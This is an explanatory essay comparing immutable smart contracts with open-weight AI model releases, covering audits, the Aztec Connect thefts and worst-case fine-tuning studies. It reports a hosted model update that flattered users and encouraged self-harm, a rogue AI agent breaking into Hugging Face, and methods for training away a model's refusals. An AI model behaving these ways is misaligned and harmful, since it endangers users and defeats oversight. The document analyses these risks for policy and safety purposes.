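# What smart contract security can and cannot teach about releasing open-weight AI models

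## What are a smart contract and an open-weight model?

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds assets and runs exactly as written whenever someone calls it. An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and modify, because its developer has published the numbers, called weights, that determine how it behaves. The two have almost nothing in common as pieces of engineering, but developers of both usually cannot patch or withdraw what they have released, as most software companies can. Smart contract developers have worked under that constraint for about a decade, often with a great deal of other people's money at stake, and have developed practices for coping with it.

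### Blockchains and smart contracts

A blockchain is a public database stored as identical copies on many computers, called nodes. The nodes group new entries (transactions) into batches (blocks), and each block contains a cryptographic reference to the block before it. These references make the record hard to falsify. According to *Technical intro to Ethereum*, part of the Ethereum project's developer documentation, changing one block would require changing every block after it, with the agreement of the whole network. If someone edits an old entry on only one computer, that copy no longer matches the others.

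Ethereum is the most widely used blockchain for smart contracts. To become a validator, a person must lock up some ether (ETH), the network's currency, as collateral. The protocol picks a validator at random to propose the next block, the others check it, and a validator who cheats can lose the collateral. Besides recording payments, Ethereum's nodes track the state of a shared virtual computer. Smart contracts are programs that run on this computer. Anyone can run one for a fee that grows with the amount of computation, and every node then carries out the same steps and gets the same result.

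A smart contract consists of functions, written in code, and stored data, both kept at a fixed address on the blockchain. The data change as people use the contract. The address can also hold ether. Anyone who can pay the fee may put a contract on the network, and anyone may call its functions by sending a transaction to its address. Contracts can also call each other, so a contract often depends on code that strangers wrote.

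A smart contract is usually compared to a vending machine, a comparison that goes back to the computer scientist Nick Szabo. The buyer puts in the right money and makes a selection, and the machine delivers without a shopkeeper. *Introduction to smart contracts*, another page of the Ethereum documentation, gives the code for a vending machine that sells cupcakes. Anyone can call the purchase function, which requires at least 1 ETH per cupcake and enough cupcakes in stock, and fails otherwise. Only the owner can use the refill function, and the code defines the owner as the account that put the contract on the network.

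Many contracts give certain accounts more power than the right to refill a cupcake machine. Whoever holds an Ethereum account's cryptographic key controls the account, and a key whose holder can upgrade, pause or reconfigure a contract is called an admin key. Some teams use a multisig to divide this power among several people, but many do not. A multisig is a contract that acts only when enough key-holders have signed, for example four out of seven. In *Not so immutable*, Salehi, Clark and Mannan (2022) searched Ethereum for contracts designed to have replaceable code and found 8,225 distinct ones. About half were each controlled by a single ordinary account, and about 14 percent were controlled by multisigs.

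Without such an arrangement, nobody can change a contract's code after deployment, not even its author. Ethereum has no operation for editing deployed code, so a developer who wants different code has to publish a new contract. The network's consensus enforces this rule, because a node that ran an altered version of a contract would compute different results from the rest and fall out of agreement with them. The nodes could agree to make an exception, but Salehi and colleagues say this has happened only rarely and under extraordinary circumstances.

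People want this rigidity because it replaces trust in a person. If Alice has read a contract's code, she can send it money knowing that the rules will not change afterwards. She has to read it well, because people have hidden malicious behaviour in code that looks innocent. Mistakes in the code are permanent too. *Smart contract security*, also from the Ethereum documentation, adds that stolen assets are extremely difficult to track, so a flaw that lets money out can be costly even if someone notices it quickly.

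The cupcake machine's code, for example, has a function for taking in ether but none for paying it out. It is only a teaching example, but if someone deployed it as written, every payment would stay at the contract's address permanently, and nobody, including the owner, could withdraw it.

### One deposit and one withdrawal

The wrapped ether contract, WETH, is a smart contract in everyday use. Many Ethereum applications work with tokens that follow a common standard, but ether does not follow it. WETH takes in ether and credits the depositor with the same amount of a token that does. Users can later redeem that token for the same amount of ether, as Packt's *Diving into the WETH smart contract* explains. The contract's main piece of stored data is a table with a number for each address, which Chainlink's *WETH9 v0.2.3 API Reference* lists under the name balanceOf.

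Suppose Alice has never used the contract, so her number is 0. She sends a transaction that calls the deposit function and carries 3 ETH. Once a validator puts the transaction into a block, every node runs the function. The contract's holdings rise by 3 ETH, the number beside Alice's address goes from 0 to 3, and the contract logs the deposit.

A week later she calls the withdraw function and asks for 1 ETH. The code first compares the request with her number. Had she asked for 4, the call would have failed at this point and her balance in the table would have stayed as it was. Since 1 is less than 3, the code lowers her number to 2 and then sends 1 ETH to her account. No employee approves the payment. The contract is sound as long as one relation holds after every call:

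ether held by the contract ≥ sum of all the numbers in the table

If that is true, every holder can redeem in full, even if all of them come on the same day.

The order of the last two steps matters because the recipient of a payment may itself be a contract, with code that runs when the ether arrives. If the withdrawal function paid before lowering the recipient's balance in the table, the recipient could request another payment while the table still showed the old balance. *The Myth of Immutability* (Qasse, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known case, the 2016 attack on an investment fund called the DAO, in which an attacker used a flaw of this kind to drain more than $60 million worth of ether. The paper recommends that such functions check the request first, then update the records, and only then interact with anything outside the contract.

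WETH has no admin key. The stored data listed in Chainlink's reference include balances, spending permissions and the token's name and symbol, but no owner. WETH is an immutable contract, which means nobody can change, pause or remove its code. If its author had put those two steps in the wrong order, nobody could have corrected the mistake.

### Weights, training and fine-tuning

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which are made of layers of simple processing units that pass numbers to units in the next layer. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, called a weight. When someone types a question, software turns the text into numbers, and the network multiplies and adds them layer by layer, using the weights, to produce the next piece of the answer. A model on a disk is therefore mostly a very large file of weights, with a comparatively short program that does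 the arithmetic.

An algorithm, not a programmer, sets these numbers during training. It shows the network examples, measures its errors and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into stages. In the first and largest, pre-training, developers train the model on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

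Pre-training produces a base model that has broad knowledge but hasn't been trained to behave in any particular way. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, more specific dataset. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiological images. Chatbot developers fine-tune a model on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its output, which is how most models learn to decline harmful requests.

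Fine-tuning changes the same numbers that pre-training produced, but needs far less computing power. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model for any purpose, if they also have the necessary computing power and expertise. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that running or fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial amounts of both.

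A reader can also learn less by looking at a model's weights than by looking at a contract's code. The rule that WETH pays out no more than a user's balance is a line of code, and a careful reader can find it. A model's tendency to refuse a request is spread across the weights, so a reader has no corresponding line to inspect.

### Hosted and open-weight models

Developers can give people access to a model without giving them the weights. A hosted model stays on a server that its operator controls. Users send it text through an app or a programming interface and get text back. Some operators let customers fine-tune a hosted model, but the altered weights stay on the server too.

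An open-weight model is one whose weights file is available for download. Many people call such models "open source", which is usually inaccurate because the developer has withheld the training data and code. Bengio and colleagues describe a seven-step scale that runs from models outsiders cannot use at all, through hosted models, to releases that include weights, data and code with no restrictions on use. The developer loses control over copies of the model at the step where the weights become downloadable. Publishing more than the weights affects how well outsiders can study the model, but it does not restore that control.

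Two OpenAI releases show the difference between hosted and open-weight models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Later that year it released gpt-oss-120b with open weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), which compares the two cases, reports that gpt-oss-120b was downloaded over 3 million times a month from one hosting site. If testers found a comparable fault in that model, OpenAI could publish a corrected version and ask people to switch, but the copies already on other people's machines would keep working as before.

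Developers choose openness because it has considerable benefits. Researchers can examine the model directly. Small organisations can build on work they could never have paid for, and a clinic can run the model on its own computers without sending patient records to anyone.

### Safeguards inside and outside the weights

A safeguard is anything meant to stop a model from helping with harm, and developers put safeguards in two places.

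Some safeguards are built into the weights. A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, reward the model for refusing harmful requests, or devise attacks on the model and train it to withstand them. These methods shape the weights themselves, so every copy of the file starts out with whatever protection they achieve.

The rest is separate software around the model. One filter may screen each request before the model receives it, and another may screen the answer before the user sees it. A hosted model's operator can also watch accounts for signs of misuse and close them. Bengio and colleagues rate filters as very effective at reducing both accidental harm and misuse, though they take extra computing power and some attacks get past them. Much of a commercial chatbot's apparent caution may come from this surrounding software.

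A filter works only if someone passes the text through it. On a hosted service, the operator does this and the user can't opt out. Someone running a private copy is also the operator, and can leave the filter out even if the developer published one with the weights. Casper and colleagues call such tools trivial to disable for anyone with access to the model, so they leave filters out of their survey of safeguards specific to open-weight models. Tse and colleagues agree that filters are easy to remove but still think they are worth publishing, because they prevent accidents, deter unsophisticated misusers and give other developers something to build on. That seems right, since a company that puts an open-weight model into a customer service tool wants the filter to work and has no reason to remove it.

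Smart contracts have a rough equivalent. Most people reach a contract through a website whose owner can block users or hide functions. Anyone who knows the contract's address can bypass the website and call the contract directly, so only the rules in the contract's own code apply to everyone who calls it. The comparison is limited because nobody can change the code of an immutable contract, while anyone can fine-tune a copy of the weights.

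Safeguards in the weights are therefore harder to remove than filters, but Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can unintentionally weaken these safeguards. They also write that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies after release. This is a little too strong, because elsewhere in the framework they rank filtering training data among the most durable defences available, and the effects of that filtering stay in the weights too.

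### The practices of contract developers

Contract developers rely on six main practices, some before launch and some after. An audit is a review by outside experts that produces a list of findings. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification in every case the proof's assumptions allow. For WETH, the specification might include the relation between the ether held and the numbers in the table. In a staged launch, a team limits the sums or the users at first and relaxes the limits as its confidence grows. An upgrade proxy is a contract at a fixed address that keeps the data and forwards calls to code that an admin key can replace. Because agreeing on an upgrade can take time, *Software Engineering Techniques*, from Ethereum Contract Security Techniques and Tips, also recommends considering an emergency stop, a switch that suspends some or all of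 a contract's functions during an attack. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay anyone who privately reports a flaw.

All six practices developed around a program that has one shared copy, which nobody can alter unless its author arranged for that in advance. Once a model is released, there are many private copies, and every holder can alter their own. Which of the six practices have a working counterpart for released models, and where does the comparison fail?

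## What exactly cannot be undone?

People who call a release irreversible may mean any of four things: nobody can change the code, nobody can delete all the copies, nobody can reverse the effects (a stolen deposit, for example), or nobody can make people forget what they learned from it, including how to misuse it. A release can be permanent in some of these senses and not in others. A series of thefts from abandoned contracts in June 2026 and OpenAI's withdrawal of a chatbot update in April 2025 help to distinguish them.

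### The Aztec Connect thefts

Aztec Connect, launched in July 2022, let people use Ethereum applications without making their activity public. A company called Aztec Labs ran a program, the sequencer, that bundled many users' transactions. The sequencer sent each bundle, with a cryptographic proof that the transactions were valid, to a contract on Ethereum that held the users' deposits.

In March 2023 the company announced that it was closing the service because it could not support it while building a successor. Under the terms in Aztec's *A giant leap toward a fully programmable encrypted zkRollup* (2023), deposits would end that month and users would have a year to withdraw without fees. After 31 March 2024 the company would switch off its sequencer, and anyone with money still in the contract would have to run withdrawal software or hope that volunteers ran a sequencer.

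Users had about $17 million in Aztec Connect at the time, according to The Defiant's *Aztec Connect to Shut Down*. They withdrew most of it, but some missed the deadline. One wrote in the Aztec forum thread *ETH still on Aztec Connect after March 31st, 2024* that they had left their ether in Aztec Connect "figuring it was safe" and could no longer get it out.

In April 2024 Aztec Labs permanently gave up its admin powers over the contract. According to the security company Blockaid's *$2.19M Drained on Aztec*, this was meant to let users keep withdrawing without depending on Aztec Labs. Aztec Labs also upgraded the contract one last time that month. The security firm BlockSec noted in The Defiant's *Aztec Connect Drained of $2.1M Through Deprecated Contract Three Years After Shutdown* that this upgrade had no outside audit.

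On 14 June 2026 an attacker took most of what was left in a single transaction. The code that checked the proofs and the code that paid out money interpreted a bundle's contents differently, which let the attacker withdraw deposits that nobody had made. The stolen funds, mostly ether, were worth between $2.1 million and $2.2 million. Blockaid, which sells monitoring software, says its system flagged the attacker's preparations six minutes before the theft. Aztec Labs noticed four minutes after it, according to Rekt's *Aztec Connect*, an anonymous but detailed reconstruction. Neither warning made any difference, because the company, by its own account, held no admin keys and could not pause or upgrade the contract. Early the next morning, someone using a different account took about $88,000 more through the same flaw.

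On 17 June an attacker took about $2.2 million from an older Aztec contract, part of a payments product that Aztec Labs had closed in 2022. The flaw was different, but the company had no admin keys for this contract either, according to The Block's *Aztec investigates $2 million exploit of deprecated payments product* (2026).

According to Rekt, someone earned a $450,000 bounty in 2023 for reporting an earlier critical flaw in Aztec Connect's codebase, which the company could fix because it still had its keys.

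### The GPT-4o rollback

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) shows how quickly OpenAI could reverse an update to GPT-4o because it had kept control of the model. The company finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April 2025, and by Sunday it had concluded that the model was behaving badly. The model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

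About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. They didn't have to do anything to get the older version back, and they could not keep the update, although OpenAI's trials before launch had suggested that users liked it.

OpenAI has no such option with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model that Casper and colleagues contrast with GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), determined attackers could fine-tune the gpt-oss models to get past their refusals, and OpenAI would then be unable to add protections or revoke access.

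### Code, copies, effects and knowledge

No one can change the code of an immutable contract. Aztec's developers had removed the faulty component of the older contract from their own codebase years before the theft, according to Rekt's *Aztec Bridge*, but the contract on Ethereum kept accepting proofs made for that component. By contrast, anyone with a copy of a model's weights can change them by fine-tuning. But a developer who releases a corrected version cannot guarantee that users will adopt it, as Bengio and colleagues note.

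Copies matter less for contracts than for weights. Aztec published the code of Aztec Connect and encouraged people to launch their own versions, but each version would have been a separate contract holding none of the original's deposits. A copy of a model's weights can do everything the original can. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misusers. But *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) points out that a takedown only stops further downloads.

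The effects of any software, including hosted models, are hard to undo. OpenAI's rollback changed the model's later answers, but not the advice it had already given or what people had done with it. Thefts from a contract are unusual in that the loss stays visible to everyone. Rekt reports that a day after the first Aztec theft, all of the money was still in the attacker's account, and nobody could take it back. After the theft from the older contract, Aztec Labs hired a firm to ask exchanges to block the funds, which can make stolen money harder to spend but does not reverse the transfer.

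A contract can directly lose only what it holds. By the time Rekt published its account, the older Aztec contract held about $50. No balance limits what people can do with a copy of a model, and a copy that someone misuses today will work just as well tomorrow. Aztec's depositors had also chosen to use the contract and had a year to leave, even if some never heard the warnings, whereas someone defrauded with the help of a modified model may not even know the model exists.

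Knowledge spreads from both contracts and weights. The security firm CertiK published the attacker's address and the transaction 86 minutes after the first Aztec theft. Anyone could then study the public record to see how the theft had worked. Whoever attacked the next morning may have learned the method this way, although nobody has established that it was a different person. Such publicity normally helps defenders too, but they can do little with it when nobody can repair the contract. After the thefts, the auditing firm TrustSec pointed out that a researcher who announces a flaw in a contract with no owner alerts every thief who is paying attention.

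Once a contract is empty, knowing how to rob it is of little use unless other old contracts have similar flaws, which Blockaid thinks AI is making easier to find. Knowing how to misuse a model stays useful for as long as people run copies of it. That knowledge can also be shared as a file. Tse and colleagues observe that after one person removes a model's safeguards and shares the result, many others can use it. Bengio and colleagues also warn that attackers may study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

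Useful knowledge is just as permanent. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, let independent researchers do safety research on a model close to the frontier. Even if DeepSeek could have recalled the weights a year later, the researchers would have kept their findings.

### One shared contract, many private copies

Because a contract is one shared program and released weights are many private copies, different people have power over each.

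| | Immutable contract | Open-weight model | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change it? | Nobody | Each holder, but only their own copy | The operator, for all users at once |
| Who can stop it? | Nobody | Each holder, but only their own copy | The operator |
| Who can observe its use? | Everyone | Whoever runs the copy | The operator |
| Who can copy it? | Anyone can copy the code, but not the deposits | Anyone who can download it or get it from another holder | The operator |

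"Nobody" has a rare exception for contracts. The network as a whole can agree to override one, as Ethereum's did after the attack on the DAO. The last column matches the powers that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) attributes to a developer that hosts its own model. The developer loses these powers over every downloaded copy.

These differences change what a repair can achieve. A single repair would have protected all of Aztec Connect's remaining depositors, because they were exposed to the same flaw at the same time, but nobody was able to make one. With open weights, thousands of people may be able to make a repair, but each of them protects only their own copy. The copies that most need a safeguard restored often belong to people who removed it on purpose.

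The two cases differ just as much in visibility. Anyone could watch the money leave Aztec Connect, and Blockaid saw the theft coming. The developer of an open-weight model usually doesn't learn of misuse. Tse and colleagues write that the developer can neither detect patterns of abuse nor trace a particular incident to its source. Even an excellent monitoring system would have been useless to Aztec Labs, which could not act on what it saw. It would also be useless to the model's developer, who would have nothing to monitor.

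### Why people want permanence

Steve Marx's *Upgradeability Is a Bug*, written for the contract auditing firm ConsenSys Diligence, explains why someone might give up the power to correct mistakes, even after a case like Aztec Connect. Suppose a stranger offers to take 1 ether from you today and pay you 2 tomorrow. It would be unwise to accept, because the stranger could keep the money. But you could safely accept if the stranger instead put 1 ether into a contract that accepts 1 more from an investor and lets that investor withdraw both after 24 hours.

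Marx then makes the same contract upgradeable. The owner can now wait until your ether arrives, then replace the code with a version that pays everything to the owner. You can no longer tell what will happen to your money by reading the original code. Marx concludes that upgradeability is itself a bug, because it brings back the need for trust that smart contracts are meant to remove.

Marx does allow some kinds of change. If every upgrade had to wait 48 hours after a public notice, an investor whose money was locked up for only 24 hours could withdraw it before the upgrade took effect. The developer could also publish a new contract and let users choose whether to move to it.

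The argument is sound about the owner, but it depends on the code doing what its readers think it does. Aztec's remaining depositors were safe from Aztec Labs but not from anyone who understood the code better than its developers did. After the thefts, a blockchain investigator known as Specter argued that the company should have withdrawn the funds and shut the contracts down properly. But a company that can withdraw everyone's funds can also keep them, and Marx wants to remove that power. Which danger is greater depends on how trustworthy the owner is and how thoroughly people have checked the code. Aztec Labs gave up its keys at a poor time, in the same month that it installed code no outside auditor had reviewed. Rekt leaves open whether that upgrade introduced the flaw or the flaw was older.

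A developer can delay giving up control, but cannot reverse the decision. The owner of a contract can wait until next year to renounce the keys, but will never recover them afterwards. Tse and colleagues make the same point about models: a developer can keep a model closed and release its weights later, but can't undo the release.

For a related reason, people want models that no supplier can change or withdraw. OpenAI gave GPT-4o users a new version in April 2025 and withdrew it within days. Withdrawing it was a good decision, but users of a hosted model have to accept bad decisions too. Someone with a private copy of a model can keep using it whatever happens to the company that made it. This matters particularly to researchers, who can't repeat an experiment on a version that the supplier has replaced.

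Tse and colleagues add that security teams can run open-weight models on their own machines when responding to an attack, and so depend less on a few closed providers. *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that a Chinese open-weight model helped contain a rogue OpenAI agent that had broken into Hugging Face. The model's maker, Z.AI, co-authored Tse and colleagues' framework and so has a commercial interest in the argument, but running a model locally is still an advantage for anyone whose supplier might refuse or cut off service in an emergency.

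The two wishes differ in whom permanence protects. Alice can rely on an immutable contract because nobody can change it, including the people she deals with through it. Someone who holds a model's weights wants to be free of the supplier's changes but still able to make their own, so this arrangement reassures only the holder. If a clinic runs an open-weight model on its own computers, a patient knows that the developer cannot have altered it but cannot tell whether the clinic has.

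## Can a review before release catch what cannot be fixed later?

Aztec Labs installed a final upgrade that no outside auditor had reviewed, then gave up the keys it would have needed to repair the contract. Teams that expect a contract to hold large sums usually pay for an audit first, because they may not be able to fix it later. Developers of open-weight models have the same reason to review a model carefully before release, though they have to look for different things.

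### How a contract audit works

The team and the auditors first agree on a scope, which lists the files the auditors will read. It often leaves out the project's website and other people's contracts that the code calls. The team then freezes the code at one exact version, identified by a cryptographic fingerprint. If the developers kept editing during the audit, the report would describe a version that nobody was going to deploy.

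The auditors first read the documentation to learn what the code is supposed to do, then read the code line by line. They also use automated tools. A static analyser scans the code for known kinds of mistake without running it. A fuzzer calls the contract's functions with many random inputs and reports any that break a stated rule, such as WETH's rule that its ether must cover all the balances in its table. These tools are good at finding mistakes that someone has already described, but much worse at detecting that the rules a contract follows are wrong.

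Auditors grade each finding by how much damage it could do and how easily someone could cause that damage, usually on a scale from critical down to informational. For example, if WETH's withdrawal function paid users before lowering their balances, an auditor would grade the mistake critical and recommend swapping the two steps. The developers fix each finding or explain why they won't. The auditors then check the fixes, since a fix can introduce a new flaw, and often publish a report that names the version they reviewed. Users can compare that version with the code on the blockchain.

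### What auditors catch and what they miss

Audit reports list the flaws that auditors found, but normally nobody learns how many they missed. The auditing company Dedaub has published a partial answer, described in *AI Smart Contract Audit* (Mansouri, 2026), using eight audits it had already completed. Two to four people had spent between 4 and 30 working days on each audit. Dedaub had AI agents examine the same code without seeing the reports, and its staff then reviewed by hand the top findings that the agents rated as serious.

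| Severity | Auditors found | At least one agent also found | Only agents found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| High | 14 | 11 | 2 |
| Medium | 39 | 15 | 14 |
| Total | 61 | 32 | 16 |

The auditors therefore missed at least 16 of 77 serious bugs, or about one in five. The true share is probably higher, because the agents found only 52 percent of the bugs that the auditors knew about. If the agents also found 52 percent of the bugs that the auditors missed, then the auditors missed about 30, or a third of the total. This rough estimate would be too low if the bugs that are hard for people are also hard for AI. However, none of the 16 was critical.

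The agents' figures combine the results of every system that Dedaub tried, and a single system did much worse. In the six of eight audits that covered contracts in Solidity, Ethereum's main programming language, the typical system found 45 percent of the serious bugs, up from 23 percent in June 2026. A single short prompt to Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra beat the complex multi-step systems that Dedaub had tested four months earlier. Such a prompt cost $13 to $22 per 10,000 lines of code, while the most expensive system cost about $756. The bugs that AI still misses tend to involve accounting and business logic, which require an understanding of what the contract is for. Attackers can use the same models, so an audit may go out of date sooner than it used to.

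Mansouri concludes that AI should not audit a contract on its own. That conclusion suits Dedaub's business, which sells audits by people, although the company also published 16 issues its own audits had missed. The sample is small, and Dedaub ran each agent only once. The original auditors worked without AI, which Dedaub's auditors now use, so the comparison does not show how well people and AI audit together.

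Several audits of the same project can still miss an expensive flaw. Euler Finance, a lending service on Ethereum, lost about $197 million in March 2023, although several firms had audited it. The flaw was in a function that Euler had added after its early audits. The security company Sherlock had reviewed the addition but missed the flaw, and later accepted a $4.5 million claim from Euler. The attacker eventually returned most of the money. One case doesn't show how often audits miss such flaws. Comparing audited with unaudited contracts wouldn't settle that either, because audited contracts tend to hold more money and so attract more skilled attackers.

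Thieves also steal a great deal of money without finding a flaw in a contract's code. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis attributed about 44 percent of the cryptocurrency stolen in 2024 to compromised private keys. That total includes thefts from exchanges that hold their customers' coins, so the share for smart contracts alone could be quite different. The largest theft on record, about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, did involve a smart contract. The attackers tampered with the software that Bybit's staff used to approve transfers. The staff then signed a transaction that handed over control of a wallet, and the contract correctly carried it out because authorised signers had approved it.

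An ordinary code audit would not have prevented that theft. Auditors may warn that one key has too much power, but they don't usually check whose laptop it is on. A single account often controls an upgradeable contract, and anyone who steals that account's key can take over the contract. Immutable contracts and published weights avoid this danger because no key controls them.

### Testing a model that others can change

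Nobody can audit a model by reading its weights, so evaluators test what it does. Capability tests measure how well it performs tasks relevant to serious harm, such as solving laboratory problems or breaking into practice computer networks. Refusal tests measure how often it declines harmful requests. For a hosted model, both kinds of test examine roughly what users will get.

Refusals are much weaker evidence of safety for an open-weight model, since users can train them away. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore recommends full-access audits, in which auditors have the weights and can modify them as an attacker might. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* explains that auditors cannot assess the risks of modification just by asking a model questions and reading its answers. AISI's researchers consider full-access audits and filtering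 the training data the two most important techniques for open-weight models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also calls for worst-case assessments to consider the harm a model could do after malicious fine-tuning.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran such tests on gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, imagined an attacker with machine learning expertise and millions of dollars for computing. This attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch but could train a finished one much further. The researchers took the attacker's role and made one version that refused almost nothing, and others that they also trained to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. OpenAI has not released any of these versions.

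Under OpenAI's risk policy, a model reaches the danger level called High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The researchers compared the modified versions with o3, a hosted OpenAI model the company had already judged below High, and with other open-weight models. The second comparison concerns marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools.

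Biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model no longer refused to answer. On long written questions about biological threats, the ordinary version scored about zero because it refused, while the modified version beat the researchers' rough estimate of expert performance. The modified version still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, and it beat o3 on only one of the internal biology tests, by one point. In further tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

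The hacking version hardly improved. The original had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too early. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

According to OpenAI's model card, an internal advisory group reviewed the work and concluded that even the modified model did not reach High in either field. OpenAI also found that another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests.

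Some of the study's limitations make gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was, and others make it look safer. Wallace and colleagues did not modify the competing open-weight models, so they probably overstated gpt-oss's lead. But they used fairly small training sets and basic tools, and they acknowledge that a more thorough effort might have drawn out more ability. They also tested a near-final version instead of the exact weights that OpenAI published. This would be a serious fault in a contract audit, where one changed line can expose all the money, but it matters less here because a model's general ability is unlikely to change much late in training.

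METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the study's methods but did not run the tests itself. According to METR (2025), OpenAI considered only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and did not ask METR whether to release the weights. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI says it adopted nine. METR had marked six as urgent and believes OpenAI carried out five of these.

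The sixth urgent recommendation was to set clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI told METR that it had fixed internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not disclose them. Readers can therefore see the model's scores but not what score would have stopped the release. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI asked it to remove a reference to an earlier draft from its published account. METR says OpenAI's review of the account did not change its conclusions. Contract developers also pay and brief their own auditors, but anyone who doubts an audit of a public contract can pay someone else to read the same code. The gpt-oss weights are public too, but an outsider would need a great deal of money and skill to repeat the study.

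### Have other developers followed?

In a March 2026 paper, Casper and colleagues wrote that they knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported tests like these before release. At least one developer has reported some since then. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes tests of two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, after the company trained away their refusals. The altered versions gave no new help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and performed about as well as existing open-weight models. Four outside organisations also tested the models before release, including FAR.AI, which looked for dangerous abilities in those same fields, and Apollo Research, which looked for scheming and sabotage.

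Thinking Machines seems to have done a less extensive review than OpenAI. It describes training the models to comply with harmful requests, but not training them to be better at biology or hacking. Its post gives conclusions without scores, so readers cannot see how close the results were.

Most developers have reported much less. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. They checked each family against four criteria for "proportional evaluation", which takes account of the particular risks of publishing weights. One family met all four, and most met none. The review ended before Inkling came out, but one more careful developer would not change these results much.

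The case for such evaluation is that existing practice developed around hosted models, whose operators can respond to problems they discover later. Casper and colleagues add that without common tests of modified models, developers have an incentive to rely on superficial safeguards. A company could train a model to refuse harmful requests, report high refusal scores and publish weights that someone else could soon modify to make the model comply. Thorough tests are expensive, and a small laboratory can't spend what OpenAI spent. That is a good reason to test weak models less, but not to skip the tests for strong ones.

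Independent testers do some of this review after release. According to AISI, GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, performed about as well on narrow cybersecurity tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was given, so an attacker would have had few refusals to train away. Findings like these help defenders prepare but come too late to affect the decision to publish the weights.

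OpenAI and Thinking Machines both justified their releases largely by comparing them with models that people could already download. Wallace and colleagues warn about relying on this comparison alone, because if each release is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every developer can truthfully say it added little while the total danger keeps growing. Open-weight models are becoming more capable in general. Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo, which it released on 1 December, beats the previous generation of closed models on a set of the company's own work tasks. A developer that compares its next model with Ergo will use a much higher baseline than OpenAI did in 2025.

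### One program or every possible version

The auditor of an immutable contract reads the code that will run. Prices and the other contracts it calls may change, but its own code will not. An evaluator of an open-weight model can test that model and a few altered versions, but other people can keep making new ones indefinitely. A model that passed its evaluation can be altered into many that would have failed, and nobody has to test those before using them, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* points out. Public sites already host millions of models, many of them variations on a comparatively small number of originals.

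*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a safety card stating that its evaluation results apply only to one specific release. Anyone who fine-tunes or redistributes the model would have to update or replace the card with new evaluations. The card would help a hospital choose between variants of a model, but it would not stop someone from modifying one to cause harm, because that person would have no reason to fill in a card.

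A worst-case study is an attempt to deal with all the versions at once. If the most dangerous version that anyone could make is safe enough, the others are too. The difficulty is finding that version:

highest capability among the versions tested ≤ highest capability among all the versions people could make

A review can therefore prove that a danger exists but not that there is none, because evaluators with other methods or a larger budget might find one that was missed. Audits have the same weakness, although formal verification tries to prove that the code has no bugs. But auditors search a fixed text, often a few thousand lines long, whereas an open-weight model can be modified after release. Casper and colleagues note that testing every way of modifying a model would take too much computing, because even ordinary fine-tuning varies with the data, the method and many settings. Most research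 has tested only fine-tuning, although other changes, such as merging two models or compressing one, can also weaken safeguards.

OpenAI had to limit the scope of its study, which covered an attacker who does all the training alone. METR gives an example of what this left out. A biology start-up might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate work and then publish the improved weights. Someone with few resources could start from those weights and benefit from training they could not have paid for.

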